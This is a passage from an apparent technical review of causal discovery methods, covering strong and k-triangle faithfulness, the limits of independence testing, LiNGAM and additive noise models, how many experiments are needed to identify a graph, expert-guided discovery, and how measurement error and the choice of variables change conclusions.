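| X₂ and X₃ | a²c + ab + c = 0 |

The first three surfaces are flat and run through the middle of the cube. The other three curve through it, and a model near any of the six violates strong faithfulness. For example, if a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and c = −0.9, no arrow is weak, but b + ac is only 0.05, and X₁ and X₃ have a correlation of about 0.04. A researcher who knew the order of the variables would only have to test whether each coefficient is zero, so only the flat surfaces would matter. PC doesn't know the order and has to consider all six correlations, so the curved surfaces matter too.

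Larger graphs have many more surfaces, and they curve more. Uhler and colleagues calculated how much of the space of coefficients violates strong faithfulness if every value between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The simplest case is a tree, where all arrows lead away from one root and no variable has two parents. A tree with p variables has p − 1 arrows. Each coefficient lies within λ of zero with probability λ, and one such coefficient is enough to violate the assumption. The share of the space that violates it is therefore at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1).

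Other graphs have the same formula with a larger exponent. With ten variables, the exponent is 9 for a tree and 46 for a single ring. It is 1,032 if one variable influences another through eight separate intermediate variables, because the eight paths can offset one another in so many combinations. The first three rows below follow from these formulas. The last row comes from simulations in which Uhler and colleagues drew 10,000 random graphs at each density.

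| Ten variables | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | at least 61% | at least 9% | at least 1% |
| Single ring | at least 99% | at least 37% | at least 4% |
| Eight intermediate variables | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | at least 64% |
| Random graphs, two neighbours per variable on average | nearly 100% | about 90% | about 70% |

So even with 100 million observations, enough for a threshold of 0.001, the guarantee would cover only about 30% of quite sparse graphs with ten variables. Uhler and colleagues also simulated graphs with three and five variables, and found that the share of violations rose with density, and with the number of variables even when the average number of neighbours stayed the same.

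Uhler and colleagues tested whether many of these violations come from weak arrows, which are arguably less important to find, by excluding all coefficients smaller than 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in size. The share of violations fell a great deal for trees and somewhat for other sparse graphs, but hardly at all for dense ones or for the graph with many intermediate variables. Strong influences can also nearly cancel when many paths connect the same variables.

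These percentages count a graph as a violation if even one of its thousands of partial correlations is too small. They are not error rates for PC, which runs only some of the tests. When Uhler and colleagues counted only the partial correlations of directly linked variables, with conditioning sets no larger than the largest number of neighbours of any variable, the share of violations among general ten-variable graphs was only slightly smaller. But even a violation that affects PC may make it miss only one line, with most of the graph intact.

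The percentages also depend on the assumption that all coefficient values are equally likely. All the surfaces pass through the point where every coefficient is zero, so the percentages would be higher if weak influences were more common than strong ones, and lower if they were rarer. Nobody knows how causal strengths are distributed in nature. The calculation still shows that the plausibility of ordinary faithfulness, whose violations have zero volume, does not carry over to strong faithfulness.

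The results are least encouraging for studies with many variables. The share of violations shrinks to zero as the data grow only if the number of variables grows more slowly than √(n / log n), even if the graph is a tree. With 10,000 observations, that expression is about 33. Uhler and colleagues therefore consider Kalisch and Bühlmann's guarantee for huge numbers of variables rather unrealistic, unless causal strengths are distributed very differently than they assume. Some score-based methods have guarantees that require a different condition about sufficiently large coefficients instead of strong faithfulness. How the two conditions compare is an open question.

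### Allowing weak arrows

Strong faithfulness excludes both near-cancellations and weak arrows. Weak arrows need not do much harm, since a method that misses an effect of 0.001 is nearly right. Zhang and Spirtes therefore proposed a milder assumption, under which the partial correlation between two variables is, in absolute value, at least k times the coefficient of the arrow between them, for some fixed positive k. The partial correlation can then be small only if the direct effect is small too.

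Weak arrows still cause problems because other conclusions can depend on them. In the pavement example, PC could orient the arrow from wet pavements to falls only because rain and the pipe form a collider at the pavement. If the pipe hardly leaks, its correlation with wetness may be too small to detect. PC then cannot identify the collider, so it has no evidence for the direction of the strong arrow from wet pavements to falls. Zhang and Spirtes prove that, under the milder assumption, every uniformly consistent test of the effect of wet pavements on falls must sometimes return "no conclusion" when this graph is the true one. They modify the procedure to return that result whenever the correlations it relies on are too small.

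In *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, Spirtes and Zhang (2014) weaken the assumption further. Triangle-faithfulness excludes cancellations only among three variables that are all joined to one another. K-triangle-faithfulness also excludes near-cancellations among them. Suppose X, Y and Z form a triangle. If Y is not a collider between X and Z, then the partial correlation of X and Z given any set without Y must be at least k times the coefficient of the arrow between X and Z. If Y is a collider, the same must hold for any set that contains Y.

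Once wealth is measured, smoking, wealth and disease form a triangle. Wealth is a common cause, so the assumption applies to the plain correlation between smoking and disease. In the model with an effect of 0.74, that correlation is 0.02, or about 0.027 times the effect. The assumption allows this model if k is 0.02 and excludes it if k is 0.1. With k at 0.1, any effect of 0.5 or more inside a triangle must leave a partial correlation of at least 0.05, and about 5,200 observations are enough to detect a correlation of that size 95% of the time. By limiting how nearly effects can cancel, the assumption also limits the sample size needed to detect an effect of a given size.

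Spirtes and Zhang prove two uniform guarantees under this assumption. The probability that their procedure draws a false line or a false arrow, or wrongly classifies a triple as not a collider, goes to zero at the same rate for all the models. So does the probability that any effect it estimates is wrong by more than a chosen margin. The second guarantee holds even when the procedure misses an arrow, because it then reports the effect as zero and the true effect can only be small.

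In return, researchers get fewer answers. The procedure is a cautious variant of SGS that classifies a triple only if all the relevant tests agree, and a setting controls how cautious it is. It treats a missing line as evidence that there is no arrow only after a further check succeeds. If the check fails, it returns "unknown" for every effect. It also needs more computation than PC and runs tests with larger conditioning sets, which makes them less sensitive. The proofs assume linear influences, normal noise, a fixed number of variables and no hidden common causes, so the theorem about hidden causes still holds.

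Spirtes and Zhang accept that strong faithfulness may be false with high probability in many fields. They also say they don't know whether their alternative is substantially more likely to hold, or whether their procedures are substantially more accurate in practice. Nobody has measured the alternative's volume as Uhler and colleagues did for strong faithfulness, so for now its main advantage is that it is a weaker assumption.

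### Testing independence has limits of its own

All the repairs so far assume normal variables, for which conditional independence is the same as zero partial correlation. Without such an assumption, the individual tests lose their guarantee. Shah and Peters proved this in 2020 for the case where X, Y and Z are continuous and we assume nothing else. If a test of whether X and Y are independent given Z gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time whenever X and Y are conditionally independent, then it also detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random one time in twenty.

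For example, to test whether height and reading are independent given age, we would like to compare children of exactly the same age. But no two children share an age if we measure it precisely enough, so we compare children of similar ages and assume that a difference of a few hours doesn't matter. Suppose instead that the far decimal places of each child's age encoded the child's height. Then age would determine height, so height and reading would be independent given age. No sample measured to ordinary precision could distinguish this from a world in which height and reading are dependent at every age.

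A test that allowed for this possibility could never conclude that the two were dependent, so every useful test rules it out by assumption. This is closely related to the earlier point that measuring a common cause that takes many values isn't enough without assuming smoothness.

Averin and colleagues sort the available tests into six families that differ mainly in their assumptions. Tests based on partial correlation are fast and work with small samples, but they need roughly normal data. Tests that compare each observation with its nearest neighbours assume very little, but they are slow and need large samples. A more recent test, by Shah and Peters, uses any machine-learning method to predict X from Z and Y from Z, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. Its false-alarm rate is correct in large samples if the predictions are good enough, so it relies on the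 quality of the predictions rather than the shape of the data. It can also miss dependences without correlation, like the one between the sum of two dice and their difference.

Every family of tests also loses power as more variables are held fixed. With 50 observations of normal data, a sample correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level. With 30 other variables held fixed, the partial correlation must reach about 0.44. Power falls faster for categorical data, because most combinations of the fixed variables' values soon have no observations.

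A good test doesn't guarantee a reliable graph, because one wrong result can cause PC to make other errors. Averin and colleagues point out that the probability of recovering the right graph can't be calculated from the power of the separate tests, and that the theory has no tools for estimating it at a given sample size. A researcher can state the error rate of each test, but not of the resulting graph.

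## What do stronger assumptions and experiments add?

Conditional independences can only narrow the possible causal graphs to an equivalence class, however much data a researcher has. In the earlier example of exercise, mood and sleep, a doctor who wants to improve patients' sleep by improving their mood therefore needs other information from an assumption about the equations, an experiment, or prior knowledge of the subject.

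### Noise that is not normal

Let X and E be two fair coin flips, each scored as 1 or −1, and let Y = X + E, where X is the cause and E is the noise. A researcher with data on X and Y but not E can fit a linear equation in each direction. The best prediction of Y from X has a slope of 1 and leaves the residual Y − X. The best prediction of X from Y has a slope of ½ and leaves the residual X − Y/2. The four rows below are equally likely.

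| X | E | Y | Residual when X predicts Y | Residual when Y predicts X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The first residual is E, which is independent of X. The second residual averages zero whatever Y is, so it has no correlation with Y. But it depends on Y, because it is always 0 when Y is 2 or −2 and never 0 when Y is 0. A linear equation with independent noise therefore fits from X to Y but not from Y to X. If the researcher knows that one of the two equations is true, they can conclude from the data that X causes Y.

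If X and E are normal, this asymmetry disappears. The second residual is still uncorrelated with Y, and because the two are jointly normal, it is also independent of Y. The equation X = Y/2 + noise then fits as well as the true one.

Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, explains the difference with the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that appears in both sums is normal. Y is the sum of X and E, and the second residual is half their difference, so Y and the residual can be independent only if X and E are both normal. Taking the sum and the difference amounts to turning a plot of X against E by 45 degrees. Two independent normal variables with the same variance form a round cloud, which looks the same after the turn. The coins form the corners of a square, which the turn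 changes into a diamond, so their sum and difference are dependent.

Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, turned this idea into LiNGAM, a method for any number of variables. It assumes that the influences are linear, the graph has no loops, and the noise terms are continuous, non-normal and mutually independent. Assuming independent noise terms rules out hidden common causes. Under these assumptions, the joint distribution determines every arrow and every coefficient.

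Each variable is then a mixture of noise terms. In the chain exercise → mood → sleep, exercise contains one noise term, mood two and sleep three. In the reversed chain, sleep contains one, mood two and exercise three. In the fork, mood contains one and the others two each. Independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals, can recover the mixtures if the noise is not normal, and with them the order of the variables. A later version, DirectLiNGAM, uses the same comparison as the coin example. It looks for a variable that is independent of the residuals left when that variable is used to predict each of the others, puts it first, removes its influence and repeats.

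LiNGAM doesn't need the faithfulness assumption. In the earlier smoking example, an exact cancellation leads methods that rely on correlations to the wrong result. But smoking and disease both contain the noise terms of wealth and of smoking. Unless both terms are normal, smoking and disease are dependent despite their zero correlation, and LiNGAM recovers the effect of 0.72. Kugler and colleagues use the same argument for a similar triangle of variables.

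If some noise terms are normal and others aren't, the data may determine only some of the causal directions. *PClingam*, a method from *Causal discovery of linear acyclic models with arbitrary distributions* (2012), combines existing approaches to recover everything that can be identified in such cases. Ni points out that when noise is close to normal, a finite sample provides little evidence about direction.

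### Can a researcher check these assumptions?

Some violations of these assumptions can be detected in the data. Kun Zhang (2022), in *Computational causal discovery*, notes that testing whether the residual is independent of the predictor also tests linearity, because fitting a straight line to a curved relationship leaves a pattern in the residuals. If the residual is independent of the predictor in only one direction of the regression, the variables can't be jointly normal.

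Passing these tests does not confirm the model, however. Suppose Y in the coin table is a candidate's score and X is a committee's decision, with 1 for accept and −1 for reject. Half the candidates score 0, a quarter score 2 and a quarter score −2. The committee accepts everyone who scores 2, rejects everyone who scores −2 and tosses a coin for the rest. This process gives each combination of X and Y the same probability as in the coin table, but here the score causes the decision. A researcher who assumed linear influences would conclude that the decision causes the score.

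This is an instance of a general fact that Zhang describes, that without some restriction on the equations, we can always write either of two variables as a function of the other and an independent noise term. Shimizu and colleagues accept that observational data can never fully confirm their assumptions, but expect trouble only from "pathological cases constructed by mischievous data designers". The committee seems a fairly ordinary case, though a researcher who knew what the variables stood for would not make this mistake.

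Hidden common causes are a more common worry. In an example from Zhang, two independent, unmeasured variables, physical activity and food consumption, affect both lifestyle and the risk of death, and lifestyle also affects the risk of death. With one choice of coefficients, the equations are:

lifestyle = activity + 0.5 × food

risk = 0.5 × lifestyle − 0.5 × activity + 0.75 × food

Substituting the first equation into the second gives risk = food, because the two influences of activity cancel. The first equation then becomes lifestyle = 0.5 × risk + activity, a perfect linear model in which the risk of death causes lifestyle. If activity and food are not normally distributed, LiNGAM will return this wrong direction however much data it is given.

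Zhang shows that the right direction can be recovered even with hidden common causes, if we also assume that every hidden variable has a nonzero total effect on each of its descendants and that every measured variable has some noise of its own. The first assumption is a version of faithfulness, and Zhang says it is not generally testable. So LiNGAM avoids the need for faithfulness only if the researcher has measured all the common causes.

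### Curved relationships

Data can also reveal the direction of causation when the noise is normal, if the relationship isn't a straight line. *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* (Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues, 2008) extended the approach to equations of the form Y = f(X) + noise, where f can be a curve and the noise is independent of X.

Suppose that X varies widely and Y = X³ + E, where E is anywhere between −1 and 1. Y is then always within 1 of X³. How precisely Y determines X, however, depends on the value of Y. If Y is 0, X can be anywhere between −1 and 1, but if Y is 27, X must be between 2.96 and 3.04. An equation that predicts X from Y therefore needs noise whose size depends on Y, which the model does not allow.

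The main exceptions to identifiability are linear relationships with normal noise, along with a few other special combinations of functions and noise. In *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2014) proved that the whole graph is identifiable under mild conditions without assuming faithfulness, though causal minimality is still necessary. Their procedure starts from the end of the causal order. The last variable has no effects, so its noise is independent of all the other variables. The procedure predicts each variable from all the others, finds the one whose residual is independent of them, sets it aside and repeats with the remaining variables.

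For two variables, there are four possible results:

| Residual independent when X predicts Y? | Residual independent when Y predicts X? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | X → Y, if the model is right |
| No | Yes | Y → X, if the model is right |
| Yes | Yes | Undecided: a special case such as normal noise on a line, or too few data |
| No | No | The model is wrong, or there is a hidden common cause |

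The last row shows an advantage over a method that always returns an arrow. But the result depends on how well the researcher estimates the curve. Ni points out that a badly fitted equation can leave dependent residuals even when its direction is right, and that accurate prediction is not evidence of causal direction.

Later models allow the size of the noise to depend on the cause, or allow a distortion after the noise enters, as when an instrument has an uneven scale. These wider classes are more likely to include the true model, but they also make it easier for a model with the wrong causal direction to fit the data. With no restrictions, models in both directions always fit.

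### Equal noise variances

Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, showed that the whole graph can be identified even when influences are linear and the noise is normal, if all the noise terms have the same variance. Suppose Y = X + E, where X and E are independent and normal with variance 1. Y then has variance 2. The reversed model, X = Y/2 + noise, also fits the data, but its noise terms have unequal variances, 2 for Y and ½ for X, so the assumption rules it out.

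If all the noise terms have the same variance, a variable with parents varies more than one without, because its parents' influence adds to its own noise. The variable with the smallest variance must therefore come first. In a chain of three variables with coefficients of 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the first variable's influence leaves variances of 1 and 2 for the others, which gives the rest of the order. This reasoning doesn't use faithfulness. Peters and Bühlmann simulated a system with an exact cancellation 100 times. Their method found the right graph every time, while PC and greedy equivalence search always returned the same wrong collider.

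The assumption's weakness is that variance depends on units. If Y is recorded in units twice as large, the result, Y/2, has a variance of ½. In the reversed equation, X = (Y/2) + noise, the noise also has a variance of ½, so the wrong direction now satisfies the assumption exactly. Rescaling every variable to a variance of 1, as many analyses routinely do, makes the assumption fail in both directions. The assumption makes most sense when variables share a natural unit, such as one quantity measured at several places. Peters and Bühlmann also allow unequal variances if the researcher knows their ratios.

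Researchers can test the assumption up to a point by comparing the best graph under equal variances with the best graph without that restriction. In simulations with ten variables and 500 observations, Peters and Bühlmann found that the equal-variance graph always scored better when the variances were equal. When they drew the variances at random from between 0.7 and 1.3, it scored better 36% of the time, and when they widened the range to 0.6 to 1.4, 7% of the time. It also scored better on two of seven real data sets of gene activity. But a good score can't rule out the case of the doubled units, where the wrong direction fits perfectly.

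A similar idea works for counts, which have natural units. If storms strike at random at a constant average rate, the number per month follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Suppose there are 2 storms a month on average, and that, given the number of storms in a month, power cuts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 plus 3 for each storm. Over many months, the mean number of power cuts is 7, but the variance is 7 + 9 × 2 = 25. The excess variance shows that something makes the rate of power cuts vary. Storms have no such excess, so they are placed first in the causal order. Ni warns that a hidden common cause or a wrong choice of distribution can also produce an excess. For yes-or-no variables, such as rain and a wet lawn, some of these restrictions no longer rule anything out.

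### What randomising one variable settles

An experiment can replace assumptions about the shape of equations. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (Eberhardt, 2012; first published 2008) gives an example with three graphs of the same form as those for exercise, mood and sleep. Randomising mood in one experiment is enough to tell them apart, because each graph predicts a different combination of responses in exercise and sleep.

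Randomising exercise instead is a worse choice. If mood responds, the chain exercise → mood → sleep is true. If it doesn't, the fork and the reversed chain both remain possible, and the doctor still doesn't know whether treating mood would affect sleep.

Randomising a variable cuts the arrows into it, so it reveals the variable's effects but not its causes. If X is randomised and Y is independent of it, then either Y causes X or there is no arrow between them. Observing the pair again without randomising X distinguishes these cases. Randomisation also restores the uniform guarantee that observational methods lack, as the smoking trial showed.

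### How many experiments does a whole graph need?

In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012, first published in 2005), Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines calculate how many experiments are required to identify a causal graph with N variables. They assume that there are no hidden common causes or loops, that faithfulness holds, and that there is enough data to judge every independence correctly.

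An experiment that randomises exactly one variable in a pair tests for an arrow from that variable to the other. An experiment that randomises neither shows whether an arrow joins them, and one that randomises both gives no information about the pair. To determine whether an arrow joins the pair and which way it points, a researcher needs either a test in each direction, or a test in one direction and an observation with neither randomised.

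If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables. In the worst case no strategy can do better, even if it chooses each experiment based on the previous result. The worst case is a complete graph in which the researcher happens to start with the last variable in the causal order and work backwards, so that each experiment cuts many arrows and reveals none.

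Randomising several variables at once, independently of one another, is much more efficient. Eight variables, for example, can be numbered in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises exactly one of them. Only variable 111 is randomised every time, so finding its causes takes a fourth round of plain observation. In general, the number of experiments for N variables is the base-2 logarithm of N, rounded down, plus one.

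| Variables | One at a time | Up to four at a time | Any number at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 7 | 5 |
| 64 | 63 | 31 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 511 | 11 |

These are counts of experiments, not participants, and each experiment may need a large sample. Achieving the counts in the last column also requires experiments that randomise 512 variables at once.

Observational data further reduce the number of experiments needed. Eberhardt conjectured, and others later proved, that if the researcher already knows the equivalence class, this number is the base-2 logarithm, rounded up, of the size of the largest group of variables that are all joined to one another by undecided lines. In a chain of a thousand variables without colliders, the largest such group has two members, so a single experiment that randomises every second variable determines the direction of all 999 arrows.

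Confirming a proposed graph can be easier than finding one. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Choo and colleagues showed that the minimum number of experiments needed to confirm a graph depends on which arrows could each be reversed alone without leaving the equivalence class. In the chain exercise → mood → sleep, only the first arrow can be reversed this way, so a researcher can confirm the chain by randomising exercise and seeing mood respond. Once the first arrow is established, reversing the second would create a collider at mood, which the independences exclude.

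*Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) proves that, with one variable randomised at a time, N experiments are necessary in the worst case, rather than N − 1, when there may be hidden common causes and biased samples. For example, if X and Y are correlated but randomising X doesn't change Y, a researcher who assumes there are no hidden causes can conclude that Y causes X. Without that assumption, a hidden common cause could explain the correlation, so the researcher has to randomise Y too.

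### Experiments without faithfulness

Experiments can also miss arrows when effects cancel. Suppose gene A directly raises the activity of gene C, but also raises the activity of gene B, which lowers C's activity by the same amount. Switching off A then leaves C's activity unchanged, so an experiment on A alone would suggest that A has no effect on C.

Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, get round this problem with hard interventions and an assumption called intervention-immediacy faithfulness. A hard intervention cuts all the arrows into a variable, as when a biologist knocks out a gene completely. The assumption is that if a researcher holds some variables fixed and the arrow from A to C is the only directed route left between them, changing A must change the distribution of C. Effects can cancel only when there are at least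 two routes, so the assumption allows cancellation.

The researcher first intervenes on each variable separately. Changing A changes B, and changing B changes C, so A must be upstream of C even though C didn't respond to A. This step shows which variables are upstream of which, but it can't distinguish the graph above from the chain A → B → C. Then, for each pair with one variable upstream of the other, the researcher changes the upstream variable while holding fixed the other possible direct causes of the downstream one. With B fixed, C responds to A exactly when there is a direct arrow from A to C.

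This assumption is much weaker than faithfulness. Uhler and colleagues calculated that the space of possible coefficients is full of near-cancellations, which strong faithfulness rules out. For linear equations with noise of variance 1, the new assumption with a margin (based on changes in the average) requires only that no single coefficient is close to zero, so only the three flat surfaces of the six in the three-variable cube matter. A random graph with ten variables and two neighbours per variable has about ten arrows. If every coefficient between −1 and 1 is equally likely, about 10% of such models violate the new assumption at a margin of 0.01, compared with about 90% for strong faithfulness. The two margins measure slightly different things, a response to a shift and a partial correlation, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

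In return, the method needs many more experiments. Their number grows with the square of the number of variables, and some must fix several variables at once. With ten genes, the first step takes ten experiments, and the second may take a comparison for each of the 45 pairs. Under ordinary faithfulness, nine single-gene experiments would be enough. If the researcher can't fix enough variables at once, some false arrows remain. Conditional independences in observational data can remove some of these, such as a false arrow from A to C in the plain chain.

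The interventions also have to be strong. In the simulations by Mazaheri and colleagues, the method had no clear advantage when each intervention shifted a variable by only one standard deviation of its noise. The proofs assume no loops and no hidden common causes, and they require interventions that are impossible or unethical in much of the social sciences. For example, researchers cannot fix people's income and education while changing their health.

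### Time order, forbidden arrows and expert judgement

Causes come before their effects, so a known order in time is the easiest way to orient arrows. If researchers know the full order and have measured every common cause, the equivalence class shrinks to a single graph, because all its members have the same skeleton and the order gives each line a direction. Researchers can then assume causal minimality instead of faithfulness, which is a stronger assumption.

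Even a partial order can be enough to make a particular decision. Suppose the doctor knows only that sleep comes after exercise and mood. This rules out the reversed chain but leaves both the chain and the fork. In both, raising mood by one unit improves sleep by 0.5, so the doctor can answer the question without knowing which graph is correct.

Time order does not rule out hidden common causes, as the smoking example showed. Shimizu and colleagues describe how researchers can even create them by cutting a long series into short windows and treating each window as one observation. If each day's temperature depends on the previous two days, the day before a three-day window influences the first two days inside it but is missing from the data. The dates may also be misleading, since a hospital file usually gives the date of diagnosis rather than the start of the disease.

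Researchers often know something about particular pairs of variables, for example that education can't change a person's year of birth. Eberhardt represents such knowledge with a graph that has five kinds of link:

- an arrow;
- no arrow in either direction;
- an arrow of unknown direction;
- either no arrow or an arrow in one stated direction;
- nothing known.

A forbidden arrow, such as the one from education to year of birth, belongs to the fourth kind. This knowledge also affects which experiments are worth running. If the only question is whether X causes Y or has no connection with it, randomising Y is useless, because X and Y will be independent either way.

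How much one known arrow narrows the possibilities depends on which arrow it is. In another of Eberhardt's examples, lines join V, W and X to one another, W, X and Y to one another, and Y to Z. Twelve of the 29,281 possible graphs with five variables belong to this class. If an expert knows that Z causes Y, Meek's rules orient every other line except the one between W and X, leaving two graphs. If the expert instead knows that Y causes Z, ten graphs remain.

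Experts answer some causal questions better than others. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, cite research in which language models did well at choosing the direction between two causally related variables but had trouble telling causation from correlation. People also confuse the two. Experts also can't easily say whether a cause is direct, because that depends on which other variables are in the graph.

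Tench and Demeester therefore rely mostly on the data to decide which lines exist. Their method runs several discovery algorithms, adds the lines that most of them agree on, and asks an expert about the disagreements, up to a fixed number of questions. They tested it with a simulated expert, a program that looked up the true graph and gave the right answer in a fixed share of cases, so they did not measure how accurate real experts are.

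That accuracy matters because an error in the expert's answer can spread as easily as an error in an independence test. In the five-variable example, suppose that in the true graph V causes W and X, which both cause Y, which causes Z. If the expert says that Z causes Y, Meek's rules also reverse the four arrows between V and Y, so one wrong answer makes five of the six arrows wrong.

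## Does the answer depend on which variables were measured?

Every method discussed so far starts from a list of variables that someone has already chosen. Woodward (2016) points out in *The problem of variable choice* that many procedures reach different causal conclusions about the same system depending on which variables a researcher uses. The effect on the conclusions is easiest to calculate when the researcher has chosen the right variable but measured it badly.

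### Noisy readings and coarse categories

Suppose that the true graph is X → Y → Z, that the influences are linear, and that X and Y correlate at 0.8, as do Y and Z. X and Z then correlate at 0.64, and their partial correlation given Y is zero. But the researcher has only a reading of Y with a reliability of 0.8, which means that 80% of the variation in the readings comes from Y and the rest is random error. The error shrinks each correlation with the reading to about 0.72, so the partial correlation of X and Z given the reading is

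(0.64 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.26

The PC algorithm's graph will therefore include a false line between X and Z. With about 185 observations, a test at the 5% level makes this mistake 95% of the time, and more data make it more likely.

Zhang's lecture slides, *Practical issues*, give the general formula. If both variables have correlation r with Y, and g² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of Y, the partial correlation is g²r² / (1 + g² − r²). It is zero when Y is measured perfectly and approaches r² as the error grows. With r at 0.8, keeping it below 0.05 requires a reliability of about 0.97, which few questionnaires reach.

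Noisy readings can also change the arrows. In the pavement example, suppose a moisture meter with a reliability of 0.8 replaces the true wetness. Rain and falls then have a partial correlation of 0.16 given the reading, and so do the leaking pipe and falls, so PC keeps both lines. Rain and the pipe are still independent, so the reading and falls both look like colliders between them. PC's output shows rain and the pipe as direct causes of falls and leaves the line between the reading and falls without a direction, although the original data supported an arrow from wet pavements to falls even if there were hidden causes.

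The problem is that the true Y is now an unmeasured common cause of the reading and of Z. FCI allows for such causes, but Zhang notes that it can't recover the graph among the true variables. Methods that rely on independent noise can fail too. In one of Zhang's examples, where the noise is uniform, the residual is independent of the true cause but not of the noisy reading of it. A researcher who knows the size of the errors can correct the correlations before running PC, but the size is usually unknown.

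Coarse categories have the same effect even when the measurements contain no error. In the earlier example, height and reading ability were independent given age, and their correlations with age were 0.8 and 0.5. If the data record only whether a child is in the older or the younger half of the sample, the older children within each half are still taller and read better. With normal variables, height and reading correlate at about 0.21 within each half. Four equal age groups still leave a partial correlation of about 0.09. Controlling for income brackets, or for whether a person smokes but not how much, carries the same risk.

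### What does it mean to set total cholesterol?

A precise variable can also be a poor choice if it adds together things with different effects. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004) with a simplified history of cholesterol research. LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, but researchers know only the total. Each component is either low or high, and the total is medium if exactly one is high.

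| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

The overall risk is about 48%, and among people with medium total cholesterol it is about 61%. But if everyone's total were made medium, the risk would depend on how that was done. A treatment that did it through high HDL would cut the risk to 10%, while one that did it through high LDL would raise it to 80%. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous.

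A randomised trial would measure the effect of whichever drug or diet the experimenters used, but its results wouldn't show that another way of reaching the same total could have the opposite effect.

The ambiguity can also make a standard procedure give a wrong result. Suppose the researchers record two more diseases. High HDL raises the risk of disease 1 from 20% to 90%, and high LDL raises the risk of disease 2 from 30% to 80%. The two diseases are independent of each other, but each is dependent on total cholesterol, which therefore looks like a collider between them. Researchers using a procedure that allows for hidden causes would conclude that changing the total has no effect on disease 1. This is wrong because a high total requires high HDL, so giving everybody a high total would raise the risk of disease 1 from 34% to 90%.

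Spirtes and Scheines therefore weaken the conclusions. They consider a second case in which only the total matters, so that the risk of heart disease is 10% for a low total, 30% for a medium total and 80% for a high total, whatever the mixture. The table gives the conclusions that remain when manipulations may be ambiguous, with the usual conclusion in brackets where it differs.

| Effect of setting | If the mixture matters | If only the total matters |
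|---|---|---|
| Total cholesterol on heart disease | can't tell | the observed risk at that total |
| Total cholesterol on disease 1 | can't tell (no effect) | can't tell (no effect) |
| Heart disease on total cholesterol | can't tell | no effect |
| Heart disease on disease 1 | can't tell (no effect) | no effect |

The second case is more informative because heart disease is then independent of the other two illnesses given the total, which is the pattern that earlier identified a genuine cause. This case violates faithfulness, since two different mixtures must carry exactly the same risk, so Spirtes and Scheines modify the assumption to allow it. Their reinterpretation doesn't cover cases where the two diseases are independent only given some third variable. No simple rule makes the output correct in those cases, and they leave open whether any general procedure could be both correct and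 informative.

*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* attributes the ambiguity to the variable itself, because the ambiguity remains even without confounding or random error. Many practitioners and philosophers, including Woodward, have responded by allowing a variable to count as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined. This constraint is sensible but hard to apply in advance. Income might fail the test, since a pay rise, an inheritance and a welfare payment may affect health differently. Researchers who had never heard of LDL would have had no reason to suspect that total cholesterol fails it.

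### The same facts in other variables

Total cholesterol loses information, since nobody can recover the two components from it. Recoding can cause trouble even when it loses nothing. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* (2007), imagines a population of pairs of particles. Their positions, P₁ and P₂, are independent, have a variance of 1 and never affect each other. A second researcher describes the same pairs with two other variables:

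C = 2P₁ + P₂

D = P₁ + 2P₂

Each researcher can calculate the other's numbers exactly. But C and D correlate at 0.8, although neither affects the other. They have no hidden common cause either, because the positions are the same facts in a different notation, not earlier events that produce C and D. So the causal Markov condition holds for the positions but fails for C and D, and a researcher who relied on it for C and D would infer a causal connection that doesn't exist.

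The problem is worse if one of the original variables affects the other. Spirtes takes the graph A → B, with B = 3A + noise, and recodes the variables in the same way. In equilibrium, each new variable depends on the other, so the recoded graph has a loop. PC would therefore be reliable for A and B but not for the recoded pair.

*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt 2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general. The title refers to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who built odd predicates such as "grue" from ordinary ones to ask why we prefer the ordinary ones. Eberhardt suggests that there may be no "correct" set of causal variables, and he examines whether interventions or a preference for simpler systems could pick one out.

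Suppose we run a test by moving the first particle by one unit, which changes C by 2 and D by 1. For the first researcher, this is an intervention on one variable. For the second, it is an intervention on two variables at once, so it can't show whether C affects D. Conversely, changing C by one unit while keeping D fixed means moving the first particle by 2/3 and the second by −1/3, which the first researcher sees as an intervention on two variables. Both researchers correctly predict the outcome of every such experiment.

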